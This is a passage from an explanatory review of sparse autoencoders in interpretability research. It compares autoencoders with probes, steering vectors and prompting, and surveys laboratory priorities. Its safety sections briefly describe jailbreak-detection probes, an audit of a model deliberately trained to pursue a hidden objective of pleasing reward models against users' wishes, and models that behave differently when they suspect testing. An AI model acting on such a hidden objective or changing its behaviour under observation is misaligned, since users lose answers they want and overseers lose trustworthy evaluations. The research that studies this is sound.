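Choi and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 artificial datasets with 768 dimensions. Ordinary autoencoders did well with smaller dictionaries and equally common features, but much worse with large dictionaries and many rare features. ConSDL recovered almost all the features in every dataset, but it takes more compute to train because it solves for the strengths on each activation separately. Across methods, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds also matched the true features more closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between seeds is therefore a useful sign of accuracy when the true features are unknown, although a method could make the same mistake every time.

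Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six other designs on real activations from two language models and two image models. With ConSDL, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of the other designs but only 1.9% above the best. The strengths of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78, which is 35.9% above the average of the other designs and 13.3% above the best. No other design was near the top on both measures. These figures are average similarities, so they are not comparable with the 30% and 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose counted as shared. All four models were small, and it is unknown whether the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

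A dictionary that is the same for every seed can still change with its width. In Pythia-160M, a narrow ConSDL dictionary had one latent for plants, while a dictionary four times as wide had several related latents for plant species, cultivation and flowers. Because the researcher chooses the width, training cannot determine whether the model's own unit is the broad concept or the narrower ones.

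## Do the features do work that cheaper methods cannot?

When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control, methods that need less compute have usually matched or beaten sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders have done better at finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, although the other methods can sometimes do this too.

### Probes, steering vectors and prompts

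A linear probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect texts with and without some concept, run the subject model on them, and adjust a vector $w$ and a number $b$ until

$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

is close to 1 for activations $x$ from texts with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The probes of Gao and colleagues each read a single latent, whereas an ordinary probe reads all *d* coordinates of the activation.

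Such a probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has only 3,585 parameters, so nearly all the compute goes into running Gemma on the labelled texts. For 1,024 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, that is less than $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. Training one autoencoder with 131,072 latents takes over 2,000 times as much, not counting the compute for producing the activations it is trained on.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model writes, in order to change what it writes. The simplest kind is the difference between two averages:

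$$w = \text{mean}(x^{+}) - \text{mean}(x^{-}), \qquad x' = x + \alpha w$$

Here $x^{+}$ are activations from texts with the concept, $x^{-}$ are activations from texts without it, and α sets the strength. If activations average (3, 1) on texts about bridges and (1, 1) on other texts, the difference is (2, 0). Adding it moves an activation in the direction of the bridge texts and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. The vector's dot product with an activation can also detect the concept.

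For every latent, an autoencoder provides both an encoder row that detects a concept and a decoder column that can steer the model. The alternative that needs the least compute is prompting, such as asking the model to mention a bridge or asking it whether a text mentions one.

### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which autoencoders would improve probes. They expected an advantage when labelled data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe that is built from a selection of ready-made concepts has less to learn. They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

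For each dataset, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token and passed it through a Gemma Scope autoencoder. They picked the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activation, ranging from logistic regression (the linear probe above) to small neural networks.

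Anyone who tries enough probes will find one that does best by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with only the standard classifiers and one who also had autoencoder probes. For each dataset, both tried every method they had, kept the one with the best score on validation data, and applied it to fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and had a slightly lower average test score than the first.

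Access to autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement under harder conditions, when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. When they corrupted up to half of the training labels, an autoencoder probe was no better on average than logistic regression.

Autoencoder probes also often generalized less well to test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. Absorption can cause similar gaps within one language.

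In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. They used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt instead of its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved the ordinary probes by combining tokens with a learned weighting similar to attention, and the share fell to 8.7%, which showed that more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

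Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test on one task that matters for safety. They trained probes to recognise when a user wants something harmful, even if the request uses a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals). They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains. The final test used other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

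The linear probe was almost perfect on the new material, with an AUC above 0.999. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could fit the training data and did well on similar test data, but they lost accuracy on the new material, where the team had expected them to do well. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

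Part of the problem is that the autoencoder discards useful information. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstruction instead of the real activation had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on the new data. The team could not tell how much of the remaining gap the autoencoder caused. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe much.

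Smith and colleagues concluded in 2025 that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, and they gave fundamental research on the method lower priority. They said their own results were not enough to justify this. They also relied on other groups' similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model, and on the fact that successes against good baselines came mostly from niche settings. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

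### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of four layers. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it. A language model can write such texts for less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept.

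The steering test gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low rating reduces it sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
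|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and its lead was larger on the 9B model. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder, so a direction that separates two sets of texts well evidently does not always change how the model writes.

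The autoencoder's poor detection score was due more to the labels than to the latents. The score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the training texts, instead of the published label, to choose the latent. They acknowledge that these automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss broader concepts. However, choosing the latent this way did not improve steering.

Choosing latents better may also improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and relabel latents, and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and the supervised procedure loses the autoencoder's main convenience of not needing labelled data. A May 2026 update from Anthropic reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will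 change the model's behaviour.

### Does better reconstruction make autoencoders more useful?

Most work on new designs has aimed at a lower reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, checked whether this brings practical gains. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures:

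| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the subject model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description |
| Sparse probing | whether one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | whether latents for first letters fail on some words |
| RAVEL | whether an edit can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
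| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes biology knowledge and spares the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing the latents for one class leaves the probes for other classes intact |

Ranking the designs by reconstruction gave a different order from ranking them by how well they separated concepts. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, a measure of reconstruction, and Matryoshka autoencoders ranked fifth of the seven designs. But between about 40 and 200 active latents, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and the removal of spurious correlations.

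Wider autoencoders reconstructed activations better and had higher interpretability scores, but most designs became worse at isolating a concept in a few latents as they widened. All of them trained on the same number of tokens, so the widest took 16 times as much compute as the narrowest. Only Matryoshka autoencoders generally became better at separating concepts as they widened, but their advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

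No single sparsity level suited every task, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise. Many scores reached most of their final value after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens, which is useful for anyone on a small budget. The researchers caution that small differences in scores can correspond to large differences in quality, especially for wide dictionaries.

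Kantamneni and colleagues also ran their probing tests on eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

These scores compare autoencoders with one another. Simpler methods beat all the autoencoders on several of the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept these tasks because they cover different aspects of quality.

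### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these negative results all concern tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Training a probe for harmful intent requires examples of harmful intent, and someone writing a prompt about a bridge must already have the bridge in mind. A researcher who wants to learn which properties of a headline attract readers does not yet have a concept to label. An autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate concepts, which the researcher can search for those that predict which headlines attract readers.

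Movva and others tested sparse autoencoders on collections such as news headlines paired with reader engagement figures. They trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described each selected latent, which gave hypotheses of the form "headlines about X attract more readers". According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

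Unreliable latents matter less when researchers use them to generate hypotheses. For example, a latent for headlines about protests that misses a third of them would be a poor detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea that protests predict engagement. The researcher can then test this by labeling the headlines directly, without using the latent again.

Latents can also reveal computations that researchers did not know to look for. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A transcoder latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. Interventions on the latents confirmed this. The researchers could hardly have trained a probe to detect this plan without first suspecting that it existed.

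Reconstruction errors are a problem for such studies, but researchers can track them. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* (agarriga) describes the usual remedy, which is to treat the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses as another component of the circuit. If that component has a large effect on the output, the latents do not explain the behaviour.

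Researchers can also find flaws in a dataset with methods that need less computation than sparse autoencoders. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, used for telling human writing from a chatbot's, a strongly predictive latent responded mainly to punctuation. The chatbot's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers also found this flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most.

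In another dataset, on grammar, a latent's predictions differed from many of the labels, and those labels were often wrong. Logistic regression also revealed labelling errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. An ordinary probe gives only one direction, which mixes everything that separates the two classes, while latents can show several differences separately.

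Smith and colleagues had a similar experience with their data on harmful intent. One of the best latents for telling harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the probes in their comparison, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

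### Looking for hidden objectives

An experiment at Anthropic came closer to a real safety investigation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even where users would not want it. Reward models grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing its objective.

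Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders along with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Searching the data by meaning, which needs no access to activations, was also a strong baseline. The game therefore shows that autoencoders can contribute to an audit, but it does not show that they were necessary for this one.

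Anthropic also uses the method on models it is about to release. Its researchers usually start from transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly, look for important active latents, and then examine those latents in other transcripts. The latents can represent, for example, distress or a model's awareness that it is being tested. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

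According to Anthropic's June 2026 update, reading the latents active on each token remains unwieldy. If 50 latents are active per token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations to read, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages, so that the same reply activates only about 50 latents.

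In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the turn-averaged autoencoder concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two kinds of autoencoder on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often name specific phrases. These scores do not show whether either list of latents adds anything for an auditor who has already read the transcript.

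### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

Google DeepMind has kept releasing autoencoders but has become less interested in improving them. In the paper on Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues say that good suites require more resources than probes and steering vectors, and that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They released the suite for tracing circuits and debugging strange behaviour, and one open problem they list is finding practical tasks on which to compare autoencoders with simple baselines.

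*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the same team published in December 2025, describes a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives an example from research on models that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The method that worked there was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

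Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating the causes of bad behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete dictionary matters less for this work, but individual latents can still be useful.

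A team at Anthropic has developed other ways to read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) aims to turn activations directly into text, because the outputs of sparse autoencoders still need interpretation. Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at that layer. Anthropic published an improved version in October 2026.

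At Alibaba, He and colleagues present their Qwen3 suite as shared infrastructure for research. To demonstrate it, they looked for latents that were active often and strongly while a model refused a request for help with hacking. Strengthening selected latents made Qwen3 models more likely to refuse. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This measure does not test whether the model still answers harmless questions properly.

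### What a shared suite changes

Most of the computation has already been done when someone downloads a finished suite. Computing all 131,072 latents for an activation of Gemma 2 9B takes about 0.94 billion FLOPs, which adds 5% to the compute needed to run Gemma. Computing one JumpReLU latent uses only its encoder row and takes about 7,000 FLOPs, the same as a linear probe, whereas computing one TopK latent requires the whole encoder.

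If 1,000 projects split the estimated $520,000 cost of training Gemma Scope, each would pay $520. The training texts for one concept in AxBench cost about a cent, so autoencoders would still cost far more for a project that needs only a single known concept. Sharing the cost makes more difference to a project that needs thousands of candidate concepts.

Supervised training can also produce a large dictionary of concept directions. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for each of about 16,000 concepts in a list of Gemma Scope labels. At 144 texts per concept, the training texts for such a dictionary would cost at most about $140. But the list of concepts came from an autoencoder. Wu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, since a supervised dictionary can be extended to new concepts without retraining but cannot be used to discover them.

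Sharing also has limits, because a suite fits the activations of only one subject model. A laboratory that wants to audit an unreleased model has to train or adapt its own suite. Studying a dataset is easier, because the latents only have to describe the texts. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can look for flaws in their data using a small open model that already has a suite, then use that data to train a larger model that has none.
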